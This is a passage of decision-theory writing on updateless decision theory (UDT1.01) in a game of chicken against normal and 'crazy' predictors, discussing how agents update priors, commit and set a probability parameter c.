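An agent that updates only on calculations must disregard what it has observed, but the observation has prompted an idea that came from the agent's own reasoning. If the idea counts as a calculation, the agent can revise its prior and swerve. If it counts as part of the observation, the agent dares and crashes. The rule doesn't cover ideas prompted by something outside the agent.

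If the early self did little computation, the result depends on whether it allowed for its own ignorance. It could have chosen a program that reconsiders whenever something happens that its prior ruled out. But if it has considered only predictors that give way, it will see no benefit in such a program, and with less computation it is less likely to consider other kinds. More computation might have led it to consider crazy predictors, but it might also have revealed a rival's commitment.

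The UDT1.01 agent judges the crash by its present beliefs, so it knows it will lose 10 by daring. It judges the deterrent value of daring by the beliefs of an earlier self that knew only normal predictors and thought a crash could never happen. Because the constraint is soft, the unforeseen loss can outweigh the earlier self's wishes, but the theory is described too informally to determine whether it does here.

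Only the open-minded agent clearly does what the designer would have wanted, and only if it chooses a sensible value of c. If it follows the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to each hypothesis, it sets c at one half. Suppose crazy predictors are much rarer than the designer thought, making up only 2% of the predictors the agent meets. The agent would then lose 0.2 per meeting on average under a policy of daring. But with c at one half it swerves, so every normal predictor dares against it and it loses 1 each time.
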